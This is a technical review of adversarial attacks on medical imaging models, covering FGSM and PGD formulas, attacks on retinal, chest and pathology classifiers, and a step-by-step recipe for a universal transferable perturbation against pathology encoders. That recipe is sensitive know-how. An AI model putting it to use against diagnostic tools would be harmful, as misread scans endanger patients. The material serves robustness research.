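# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging foundation models and the evidence on their robustness

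## What is an adversarial input, and which models are attacked?

Medical imaging foundation models are large neural networks that developers train once on broad collections of images and then reuse for many diagnostic tasks. The images are scans of stained tissue in pathology, and X-rays, CT and MRI scans in radiology. An adversarial input is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail, though a person would notice little or no difference. The change, called an adversarial perturbation, differs from ordinary blur or noise because an algorithm has searched for it, usually guided by the model's own response. The basic methods come from mid-2010s research on everyday photographs.

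### The models

A whole-slide image, the digital scan of a complete glass slide, often holds billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles (or patches). A tile encoder, such as UNI2-h or Virchow2, turns each tile into a list of numbers, its features, and a small classifier turns the features into an answer such as "tumour" or "normal tissue". The encoder does nearly all the work of recognising tissue, so the classifier can be very small. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression, which typically took under two seconds to train on features that the encoder had already computed.

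Slide-level models such as CHIEF and TITAN add an aggregator, a second network that combines the features of all tiles into one description of the slide. A laboratory can use the same description to classify a tumour, grade it or predict a mutation.

Vision-language models relate images to text. CONCH compares the features of a tile with the features of phrases such as "an image of" followed by a tissue type, and picks the best match. SlideChat passes the features of a slide's tiles to a large language model, which writes answers to questions about the slide.

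Segmentation models outline a structure by labeling every pixel. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which is general-purpose rather than medical, outlines the object a user marks with a point or a box.

All these designs contain an image encoder, and many tools may use the same one. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the encoder did not need to know the task. They froze the weights of DINOv2, a general vision encoder, and trained two small add-ons, one to classify photographs and one to segment them. On clean images, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time, and the segmentation scored 81.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true outlines. An attack computed against the segmentation add-on cut its score to 9.2 but reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 40.6%. When the researchers ignored both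 add-ons and pushed the encoder's features away from their original values, classification accuracy fell to 0.1% and the segmentation score to 11.6.

Retraining the encoder can make these attacks much less effective. In a further test on photographs, Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 weights and applied them to retrained versions. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after a light retraining that adds small adapter matrices, and 92.4% after a full retraining of all weights. The shared encoder is therefore a common weakness mainly among models that leave its weights unchanged or nearly so, as is common practice in pathology.

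### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights, which stay fixed during the attack. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's problem as a search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within a set of allowed changes:

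maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attack may change any pixel value. This is called an ℓ∞ limit, and it allows the attack to change every pixel. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to each pixel's three values.

Against a foundation model the attacker can replace the loss with the change in features. If f is the encoder and d a measure of distance between two lists of features, the problem becomes:

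maximise d( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over δ, subject to the same limit

This version doesn't use y, so the attacker needs neither the diagnosis nor the classifier. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines d as the squared difference between slide descriptions and adds a second limit, on the number of tiles the attacker may alter. Both Wang and colleagues and Pulfer and colleagues instead minimise cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature lists and ignores their lengths.

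The simplest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, raising each pixel value by the full ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative.

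Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an early version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, changing each pixel by one grey level per step, for 5 steps at a budget of 4 grey levels and 20 steps at a budget of 16. In their tests on 50,000 photographs, the one-step method halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets had little further effect until they reached 32 grey levels. Repeated small steps caused more errors at budgets below 48, with finer changes to the image.

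In the feature version, the feature distance is zero when δ is zero. This is its lowest possible value, so in exact arithmetic the gradient vanishes and gives no direction for the first step. Starting from a random point inside the budget solves this.

PGD finds an input with a high loss, though not provably the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, and they concede that isolated inputs with higher losses may exist. A model that withstands PGD has therefore passed a hard test, but it is not guaranteed to withstand every attack.

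### One gradient step on three pixels

In an invented example, a logistic regression estimates the probability that a three-pixel image shows a tumour. It multiplies the grey levels by the weights 0.05, −0.08 and 0.03, adds the products and subtracts 5. For grey levels of 120, 80 and 200, the score is 6 − 6.4 + 6 − 5 = 0.6, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 65%. The image does show a tumour, so the model is right.

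For this model the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, where p is the probability of the correct answer. With p = 0.65 and a budget of 4 grey levels, one FGSM step looks like this:

| Pixel | Grey level before | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Grey level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.05 | −0.018 | 116 |
| 2 | 80 | −0.08 | +0.028 | 84 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.03 | −0.011 | 196 |

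The score falls by 4 × (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.03) = 0.64, to −0.04. The probability of tumour is now 49%, so the model's answer changes to "no tumour". This step is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, but it is only an approximation for a deep network.

Random noise of the same size would probably have failed, because only one of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 4 grey levels changes the answer here. In a real tile, noise has almost no chance of working, but an attack is much more likely to succeed. A colour tile of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects of small changes to all of them add up. With the same limit of 4 grey levels, an attacker can shift the score by 0.64 even if the weights have an average size of only about one millionth per grey level. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that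 adversarial inputs exist because the summed effect grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any pixel stays fixed.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion attacks, which include adversarial perturbations, alter the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker tampers with training images, their labels or the model's weights. A backdoor attack requires access at both stages because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the image the model is meant to misread.

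Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model and study its outputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target. NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and calls everything between the two extremes grey-box. By that definition, Liu and colleagues study a grey-box attacker, who has the encoder and the aggregator but knows nothing about the diagnostic task built on them. This assumption is realistic where developers publish their weights. Wang and colleagues obtained all seven of their main pathology encoders from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. White-box tests are useful even where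 no real attacker would have such access, because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. To make PGD targeted, the attacker replaces y with the desired answer and decreases the loss instead of increasing it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for each photograph, which produced errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when the only possible answers are tumour and no tumour. The distinction matters much more with nine tissue types, because confusing two kinds of healthy tissue may do no harm, while calling a carcinoma normal could.

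Perturbations also differ in how many images they fit. An image-specific perturbation suits one image, and its maker needs a copy of that image beforehand. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for all images, which the attacker finds by maximising the average over a training collection:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over a single δ, subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel value

Wang and colleagues tie the choice of pattern to what an attacker knows about a patient. Someone with a digital copy of the tissue can fit a pattern to each tile, someone who knows only the tissue type or diagnosis can fit one to that class, and someone who knows nothing needs a universal pattern. The team fitted its universal pattern to 900 tiles in about 13 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, using the feature version of the objective. Its tile-specific patterns did little damage on other tiles.

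### Measuring the damage

Accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on the same images under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, but papers can differ in what they count. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and only 20 of those 80 correctly under attack. The accuracy drop is 60 percentage points. The success rate is 75% if only the 80 images the model first classified correctly are counted, and 80% if every wrong answer counts, including the 20 images it misclassified without an attack.

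The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on the threshold at which a clinic calls a score positive, so an attack can change which images are called positive without changing AUROC.

In a hypothetical example, four tumour tiles score 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and four normal tiles score 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. The threshold is 0.5. An attacker lowers scores by 0.22, first on all eight tiles and then on the tumour tiles only.

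| | Accuracy | Tumour tiles called normal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Attack on all tiles | 50% | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Attack on tumour tiles only | 50% | 4 of 4 | 0.81 |

The model misses every tumour in both attacks, but in one of them the AUROC is still perfect because every tumour tile still ranks above every normal one. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the attacks. Reporting only one measure can therefore hide either the missed tumours or the difference between the attacks. A success rate is also hard to interpret without its denominator.

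### Budgets on one scale

Most digital images store each value in 8 bits, as a whole-number grey level from 0 to 255. Some papers state the budget in grey levels and others as a fraction of the full range. Dividing grey levels by 255 converts them to fractions, so 4/255 is 0.016, 8/255 is 0.031, 16/255 is 0.063 and 20/255 is 0.078. Pulfer and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, and Wang and colleagues use 20/255, two and a half times as much.

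A budget given as a decimal can mislead if its scale isn't stated. The best-known picture in this literature, from Goodfellow and colleagues, has a budget of 0.007. This is one grey level, because the number refers to values after the network has rescaled its input. Read as a fraction of the pixel range, it would be 1.8 grey levels. A budget also doesn't measure visibility directly. Kurakin and colleagues judged changes of up to 16 grey levels to look like slight noise, if anyone noticed them at all, but they were looking at everyday photographs, not medical images.

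A perturbation also has a minimum size, because saving an image in 8 bits rounds every value to the nearest whole number. A pixel of 120 that an attack has raised to 120.4 goes back to 120, and one raised to 120.6 becomes 121. If every value has moved by less than half a grey level, or 0.002 of the range, the saved file is identical to the original. An attack below this minimum can succeed in an experiment that keeps its images in memory as decimal numbers, but nobody could deliver it in an ordinary 8-bit file. The minimum applies only to the finished image, so the individual steps of an attack can be smaller. Wang and colleagues used steps of about 0.11 grey levels, which built up to the full 20 over many repetitions. A 12-bit file, common in radiology, has 4,096 levels and preserves changes sixteen times finer. An attacker who can alter the numbers after the software has opened the file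 avoids the rounding.

The safest test is to save the attacked image, reload it and then run the model, as Pulfer and colleagues did. Other handling can also undo a perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues proposed measuring this with the destruction rate. It is calculated over images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and is the share that the model classifies correctly again once the attacked image is transformed. When they printed attacked images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, a large fraction still caused errors. Pulfer and colleagues report that resizing or flipping the image undoes their perturbations.

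## What did attacks on earlier medical image classifiers show?

Before foundation models became common, medical imaging groups trained a separate classifier for each diagnostic task, usually by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and retraining it on medical images. The attacks on these classifiers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, are now of historical interest because the networks were smaller and each served a single task. They led to two broad claims that hold only under narrow conditions: that medical images are easier to attack than photographs, and that vision transformers, the network design behind most current pathology encoders, are inherently resistant to attacks.

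### Retinal, chest and skin images

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks on three classifiers modelled on leading published systems. One detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, one detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up skin images. All three were ResNet-50s, a common type of convolutional neural network (CNN), which analyses an image using filters that each cover a small region.

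The team ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02 and judged the changes invisible. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that cover part of the image. Patch training averages over many images, positions and rotations, so one patch works on any image. As a control, they pasted in ordinary medical images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. For the black-box attacks, they computed the perturbation or patch on a second, independently trained ResNet-50.

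| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The ordinary patches did far less damage, so hiding part of the image explains little of the effect. However, the black-box conditions favoured the attacker because the second model had the same architecture as the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that the two models also had the same training data.

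### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used the same three tasks to find the smallest perturbation limit at which nearly every white-box attack succeeds. With a limit of 1/255, PGD cut the accuracy of their ResNet-50s to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. They wrote that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255, so medical images must be much easier to attack.

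That comparison is uneven because their attacks were untargeted, whereas the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks by Kurakin and colleagues, which had to produce one particular answer out of a thousand. Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted attacks did serious damage with much smaller perturbations. The chest X-ray classifier was also a weak test case. It was right on 94% of clean images, but its AUROC was only 0.61, against 0.94 for Finlayson and colleagues on the same task. Much of its accuracy may reflect a large share of healthy images.

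Ma and colleagues gave two reasons for the vulnerability. The first was that biological texture fills much of a medical image, so more of its area affects the model's output, though they conceded that some photographs are just as complex. They put more weight on the second reason, network size. A ResNet-50 designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object has far more capacity than a two-way diagnosis needs, and its loss can rise very steeply around each image. Plots of the loss around sample images showed steep slopes for medical images and flat ones for photographs. But every medical classifier in the study was a ResNet-50, so the experiments did not test whether a smaller network would resist attacks better on the same task.

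Bortsova and colleagues found that when attackers lacked access to the target model's weights and computed perturbations on another model, the perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect. They concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in this black-box setting. Perturbations of about 2.5 grey levels were faintly visible on chest X-rays but almost invisible on retinal and pathology images. A smaller perturbation on one type of image may therefore be at least as easy to notice as a larger one on another.

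Ma and colleagues also found that a simple detector, trained on the classifier's internal features, separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC above 0.98. But the attacks were not designed to evade it, and the researchers expected that perturbations concentrated on diseased regions might fool both the classifier and the detector.

### What made attacks transfer

Bortsova and colleagues computed black-box attacks on a substitute (surrogate) model and varied how closely it matched the target. They used two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on three tasks: diabetic retinopathy, chest X-ray findings, and breast cancer metastases in lymph node tiles. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over the FGSM and PGD attacks and both CNN designs. Lower values mean the attacks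 transferred better.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both trained from random weights** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| **Both pretrained on ImageNet, same data** | | | |
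| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Different training data weakened the attack even though the two sets were the same size and came from the same source. As a check, the team shuffled the perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of change but destroys the pattern. At this budget, the shuffled noise lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.01, so nearly all of the damage came from the pattern.

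Pretraining had the largest effect on retinal images, where attacks transferred better between two pretrained models of different designs than between two models of the same design that had started from random weights. The opposite was true on the lymph node task, where pretraining had not improved performance on clean images. Bortsova and colleagues inferred that attacks transfer better the more both models keep of what they learned from ImageNet, because this brings their decision boundaries closer together. The evidence for this link is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks. But when the target had a tenth of the usual training data, pretraining increased transfer on all three, including the lymph node task.

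If this explanation is right, it matters more for pathology tools that use the same encoder with its weights unchanged, because the ImageNet classifiers shared only their starting weights.

### The first attacks on pathology tiles

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a smaller CNN, to detect tumour cells in breast tissue. Their dataset had 1,157 tiles with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none. The classifier reached 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. A PGD attack with full access to the weights changed the classifier's prediction on every attacked tile, even when it could change each pixel value by at most 0.5.

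The researchers described 0.5 as the smallest change that can alter a pixel value. This is exactly the rounding limit of 8-bit storage, so the experiment shows extreme sensitivity but not how much of the effect would remain in a saved image.

A universal pattern fitted to tumour tiles from the training set worked almost as well. It caused the model to misclassify 319 of 376 unseen tumour tiles (84.8%) as "no tumour", counting only tiles the model had classified correctly before the attack.

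One pathologist labelled 20 tumour tiles in their original and attacked versions, without knowing the right answers, to test whether the perturbations would also mislead a person. In two sets, the pathologist recognised 17 and 18 of the originals, and 18 of the attacked tiles each time. The attack had fooled the model on all 20. This is good evidence that the tumour stayed recognisable, but the pathologist was asked to find tumour cells, so the test didn't measure whether the perturbation was visible.

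Foote and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's answer. On clean tiles the maps highlighted tumour cells, as a pathologist would hope. But the model still failed under tiny changes, so a plausible map is not evidence of robustness.

### A CNN and a vision transformer compared

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of squares and compares every square with all the others, so it can relate distant parts of the image from the first layer. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with a ResNet-50 on two tasks. The first was to distinguish clear cell, papillary and chromophobe kidney tumours. The models were trained on data from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US collection, and tested on data from 249 patients in Aachen.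 The second was to distinguish intestinal from diffuse stomach cancer, with 191 patients from the same collection for training and 249 from Bern for testing.

The team drew 100 random tiles from each slide, gave every tile its slide's diagnosis as a label, and averaged the tile predictions for the final answer. It trained each model five times. Without an attack the two designs performed equally well. Under white-box PGD they did not:

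| PGD budget (ε) | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means the ResNet ranked every stomach cancer the wrong way round. The transformer did significantly better on stomach cancer at all three attack strengths. On kidney cancer, the p-values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, uncorrected for multiple testing, so its advantage at the weakest attack is uncertain.

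In a wider comparison, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran six attacks on 450 kidney tiles. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used FAB, a gradient method that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square, a black-box method that alters randomly placed square regions. AutoAttack combines PGD, FAB and Square. AdvDrop removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

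| Attack success rate | ResNet, ε = 0.0015 | Transformer, ε = 0.0015 | ResNet, ε = 0.1 | Transformer, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0% | 12.9% | 64.2% | 55.1% |
| PGD | 50.2% | 14.4% | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| FAB | 44.4% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Square | 24.0% | 3.1% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack | 48.7% | 13.3% | 54.9% | 55.8% |

AdvDrop, whose strength is measured on its own scale, succeeded on 56 to 69% of tiles against the ResNet and 45 to 62% against the transformer at the three settings tested.

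To test whether size or more pretraining data explained the transformer's advantage, the team added BiT, a CNN with more parameters and more pretraining than the ResNet. BiT did worse than the ResNet under FAB and AutoAttack but better under Square, and it was far more vulnerable than the transformer at the small budgets. Size and pretraining data alone therefore don't explain the difference.

### Do transformers give inherent protection?

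Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommended them for pathology products because they provide inherent protection. Their own figures suggest a smaller advantage. PGD fooled the transformer on 14.4% of tiles at a budget of 0.0015 and the ResNet on the same share at 0.00025, so by this measure the transformer withstood about six times the budget. At 0.1 the advantage had almost gone, and three of the five attacks succeeded slightly more often on the transformer.

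The main perturbation budgets (ε) were also extremely small. The article doesn't give their pixel scale, but it can't be 0 to 255, because a doctor could see the noise at values well below 0.5, the largest used in an accompanying visibility test. On a scale of 0 to 1, the three budgets are 0.06, 0.19 and 0.38 grey levels, and on a scale of −1 to 1 they are half as large. Either way, saving the image in 8-bit form would erase changes this small, so the comparison shows how sensitive the two designs are but not what an attacker could achieve with a saved image.

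The results at a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 25 grey levels, are also hard to interpret because the attacks were probably not at full strength. None of them fooled the undefended ResNet on more than 64% of tiles, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a similar network to zero with a budget of 0.02. PGD did no better than the one-step FGSM, and AutoAttack did worse than PGD, one of its components. Bortsova and colleagues list such comparisons among the checks for whether an attack is working properly. If the attacks were too weak, both designs are more vulnerable at 0.1 than the table suggests.

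Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues considered these larger attacks of little practical importance because they judged 0.1 to be at the threshold of human perception. They based this on a small test in which one doctor, who did not know the attack strengths, looked at three kidney tiles, each attacked with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and marked whether noise was detectable. A curve fitted to the answers gave detection thresholds of 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer. Both are above 0.1, so by this test the doctor would have missed an attack of that strength more often than noticed it. Bortsova and colleagues began to notice changes in pathology tiles at a few grey levels, far below both thresholds, but they had the original image beside the attacked one.

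Research on everyday photographs gave mixed support to the idea that transformers are inherently protected against attacks. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks in ophthalmology, reports that Naseer and colleagues found transformers more robust than CNNs to adversarial patches, but that Mahmood and colleagues found them just as vulnerable to white-box attacks. The review also cites a theoretical analysis in which Wang and Ruan concluded that self-attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate the squares of an image to one another, helps large models only against weak attacks.

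Later attacks broke transformer-based foundation models at larger budgets, 8/255 in tests by Pulfer and colleagues and 20/255 in tests by Wang and colleagues. On the 0-to-1 scale, these are about 21 and 52 times the largest of the three main budgets in the kidney and stomach tests, so a sixfold advantage would not have been enough. The transformer's advantage came from its gradients, which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. With smaller gradients, a change of a given size moves the output less, but an attacker can compensate with a larger budget, so the two findings are compatible.

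## Does an attack built on one pathology model fool the others?

If a company keeps the weights of its diagnostic tool's encoder secret, an attacker would need a perturbation that transfers from a public encoder. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a universal pattern they call UTAP (universal and transferable adversarial perturbation). *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, an earlier preprint by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), described the same attack but did not include the later tests on convolutional networks and vision-language models.

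UTAP is the size of a tile, 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker computes it on one encoder (the source) and adds it to every tile that another encoder (the target) processes.

### How the pattern is computed

The attack minimises the cosine similarity between the features of each attacked tile and those of its clean version. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker's problem is:

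minimise (1/N) Σᵢ cos( f(xᵢ + M ⊙ δ), f(xᵢ) ) over a single δ, subject to |δ| ≤ 20/255 at every pixel value

Here f gives the encoder's summary of the whole tile, which a vision transformer builds up in an extra element called the classification token. M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with the pattern pixel by pixel. The computation runs as follows:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros and take five training tiles.
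2. Divide the pattern into a 16 × 16 grid of small squares, keep 130 of the 256 squares at random and blank out the rest.
3. Add what remains of the pattern to the five tiles, and run the clean and attacked versions through the source encoder.
4. Compute the gradient of the cosine similarity, ignoring any effect the pattern has through the transformer's attention weights.
5. Change the pattern by a small step that lowers the similarity, and clip every value to within 20 grey levels of zero.
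6. Repeat with five new tiles and a new mask.

Ten passes through 900 tiles in batches of five make 1,800 steps. Starting from zero is odd because the gradient should vanish there, but rounding errors presumably give the first step a direction.

Wang and colleagues set the step size with a factor θ:

α = εθB / (255 · L · N)

There are LN/B steps, where L is the number of passes, N the number of training tiles and B the number of tiles per step. Without clipping, a pattern value that moved by the full step in the same direction every time would move θ times the budget in total. At the default θ of 10, many values therefore end up at the limit of plus or minus 20 grey levels.

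Masking and omitting the attention gradient both weaken the attack on the source encoder but improve its transfer to other models. Masking removes about half of the pattern at every step, so every part of the pattern has to work in many combinations with other parts, without depending on any particular one.

The attention gradient matters because a pattern can disturb a transformer in two ways. It can change the information in each square of the image, or it can change the attention weights, which determine how much each square draws on the others. Wei and colleagues' method, Pay No Attention, treats these weights as fixed when computing the gradient. The encoder still runs normally, but the gradient leaves out the effect of changing the attention weights. Wang and colleagues argue that encoders distribute attention in only partly similar ways, so a pattern that exploits one encoder's attention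 has little effect on another.

Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, support the trade-off. Without either technique, the pattern damaged the source more and the other encoders much less. Leaving out only the masking gave the worst transfer, and leaving out only the attention technique also reduced it. Replacing cosine similarity with the usual classification loss weakened the attack on every other encoder, which fits the idea that a pattern aimed at one classifier's decision boundaries works less well against a model with different boundaries.

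### Results on colorectal tissue

The main experiment used a public collection of 100,000 tiles from 86 slides of colorectal cancer and normal tissue, in nine classes such as tumour, normal mucosa, fat and smooth muscle. Wang and colleagues fitted the pattern to 100 tiles per class and tested it on 7,180 tiles from 50 other patients. Each encoder had its own classifier, trained on clean tiles.

The table gives the results for a pattern computed on UNI2-h. The transfer ratio in the last column is the drop in accuracy on the target divided by the drop on the source. For Virchow2, the ratio is (97.23 − 25.52) / (97.37 − 12.27) = 0.84.

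| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (source) | 97.37% | 12.27% | 85.1 | 1 |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% | 71.7 | 0.84 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% | 47.7 | 0.56 |
| CONCH (see below) | 95.6% | 78.9% | 16.7 | 0.20 |

Random guessing among nine classes would be right about 11% of the time, so the attack left UNI2-h with almost no useful information about tissue type. The accuracy of Virchow, the predecessor of Virchow2, fell to 24.5%.

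The CONCH figure is less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "fixed" and the attack external, so they did not compute it on CONCH. They probably used the UNI2-h pattern, but their main text doesn't name the source. If they used a different pattern, the ratio of 0.20 has the wrong denominator. Even this small drop in accuracy means that CONCH's error rate rose almost fivefold, from 4.4% to 21.1%. When CONCH instead matched tiles to written class names, without a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

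UTAP is an untargeted attack. On UNI2-h it spread the predicted probabilities over many wrong classes, and the spread differed between encoders. An attacker could use it to make a tool unreliable, but not to make the tool specifically classify tumours as normal tissue. In plots of the encoder's features, clean tiles formed separate clusters by tissue type, while attacked tiles formed a single cluster.

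Smooth muscle tiles resisted the attack better than other classes on all the encoders. Wang and colleagues attribute this to muscle's even texture, which fine noise may not disrupt. That explanation is incomplete, because fat tiles are mostly empty space and yet were more vulnerable. Alternatively, the bunched features may tend to fall on the muscle side of the classifiers' boundaries, in which case muscle tiles would be classified correctly whatever the encoder had recognised. A table showing how the attacked tiles were classified could distinguish between the two explanations.

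### Was it the pattern or just the noise?

Wang and colleagues added random noise to the tiles to check whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, drawing each value uniformly from −20 to 20 grey levels. The noise barely changed the accuracy of any of the foundation models.

This is good evidence that the pattern's structure matters, but the noise was also weaker than UTAP. Uniform noise between −20 and 20 has a mean square of 20²/3, or about 133. A pattern with every value at the limit has a mean square of 400, and many of UTAP's values are at the limit. A stricter control would shuffle UTAP's own values among the pixels, as Bortsova and colleagues did with their perturbations. This would probably not overturn the conclusion, because the noise had almost no effect while UTAP caused an 85-point drop.

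The comparison with FGSM is harder to interpret. FGSM was far weaker than UTAP, reducing accuracy to 67.2% on UNI2-h and 70.5% on Virchow2, but it used only one step, compared with UTAP's 1,800. It also targeted the classifier's output instead of the features. The result shows that UTAP beats a simple method from 2014, but not how it compares with other attacks designed to transfer between models.

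The transfer ratio doesn't measure how much damage an attack does. FGSM lowered accuracy by 30.2 points on UNI2-h and 26.7 on Virchow2. Its ratio of 0.89 was slightly higher than UTAP's, although it did much less damage to both encoders. UTAP's ratio also depends on the perturbation budget. UTAP already reduces UNI2-h to nearly random guessing, so a larger budget could hardly lower its accuracy further, but would keep lowering the other encoders' accuracy and push their ratios towards 1. The ratio is useful for comparing targets under the same attack, but it should always appear next to the accuracies.

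### What the uneven transfer means for a hidden model

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with each of seven encoders as the source and all seven as targets, which gives 42 pairs of different models. They report high transfer for every pair.

The seven models come from only four developers, so they are not fully independent. Paige made Virchow and Virchow2, Bioptimus made H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini, and two other developers made UNI2-h and Prov-GigaPath, one each. H0-mini is a small model trained to imitate H-optimus-0. Transfer between models from the same developer is only weak evidence that an attack would work on another developer's model, so the pairs that cross developers, such as UNI2-h to Virchow2, matter most.

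If an encoder is secret, a mild result against one pattern is only weak evidence that it is safe. The attacker can choose the source model, and a pattern built on a more closely related one may do far more damage. The encoder's robustness should therefore be judged by its lowest accuracy across all the source models an attacker could plausibly obtain. CONCH's apparent resistance to transferred patterns also offers limited protection because its weights are public, so an attacker can build a pattern directly on it. Wang and colleagues did this when they attacked SlideChat, which uses CONCH to read its tiles.

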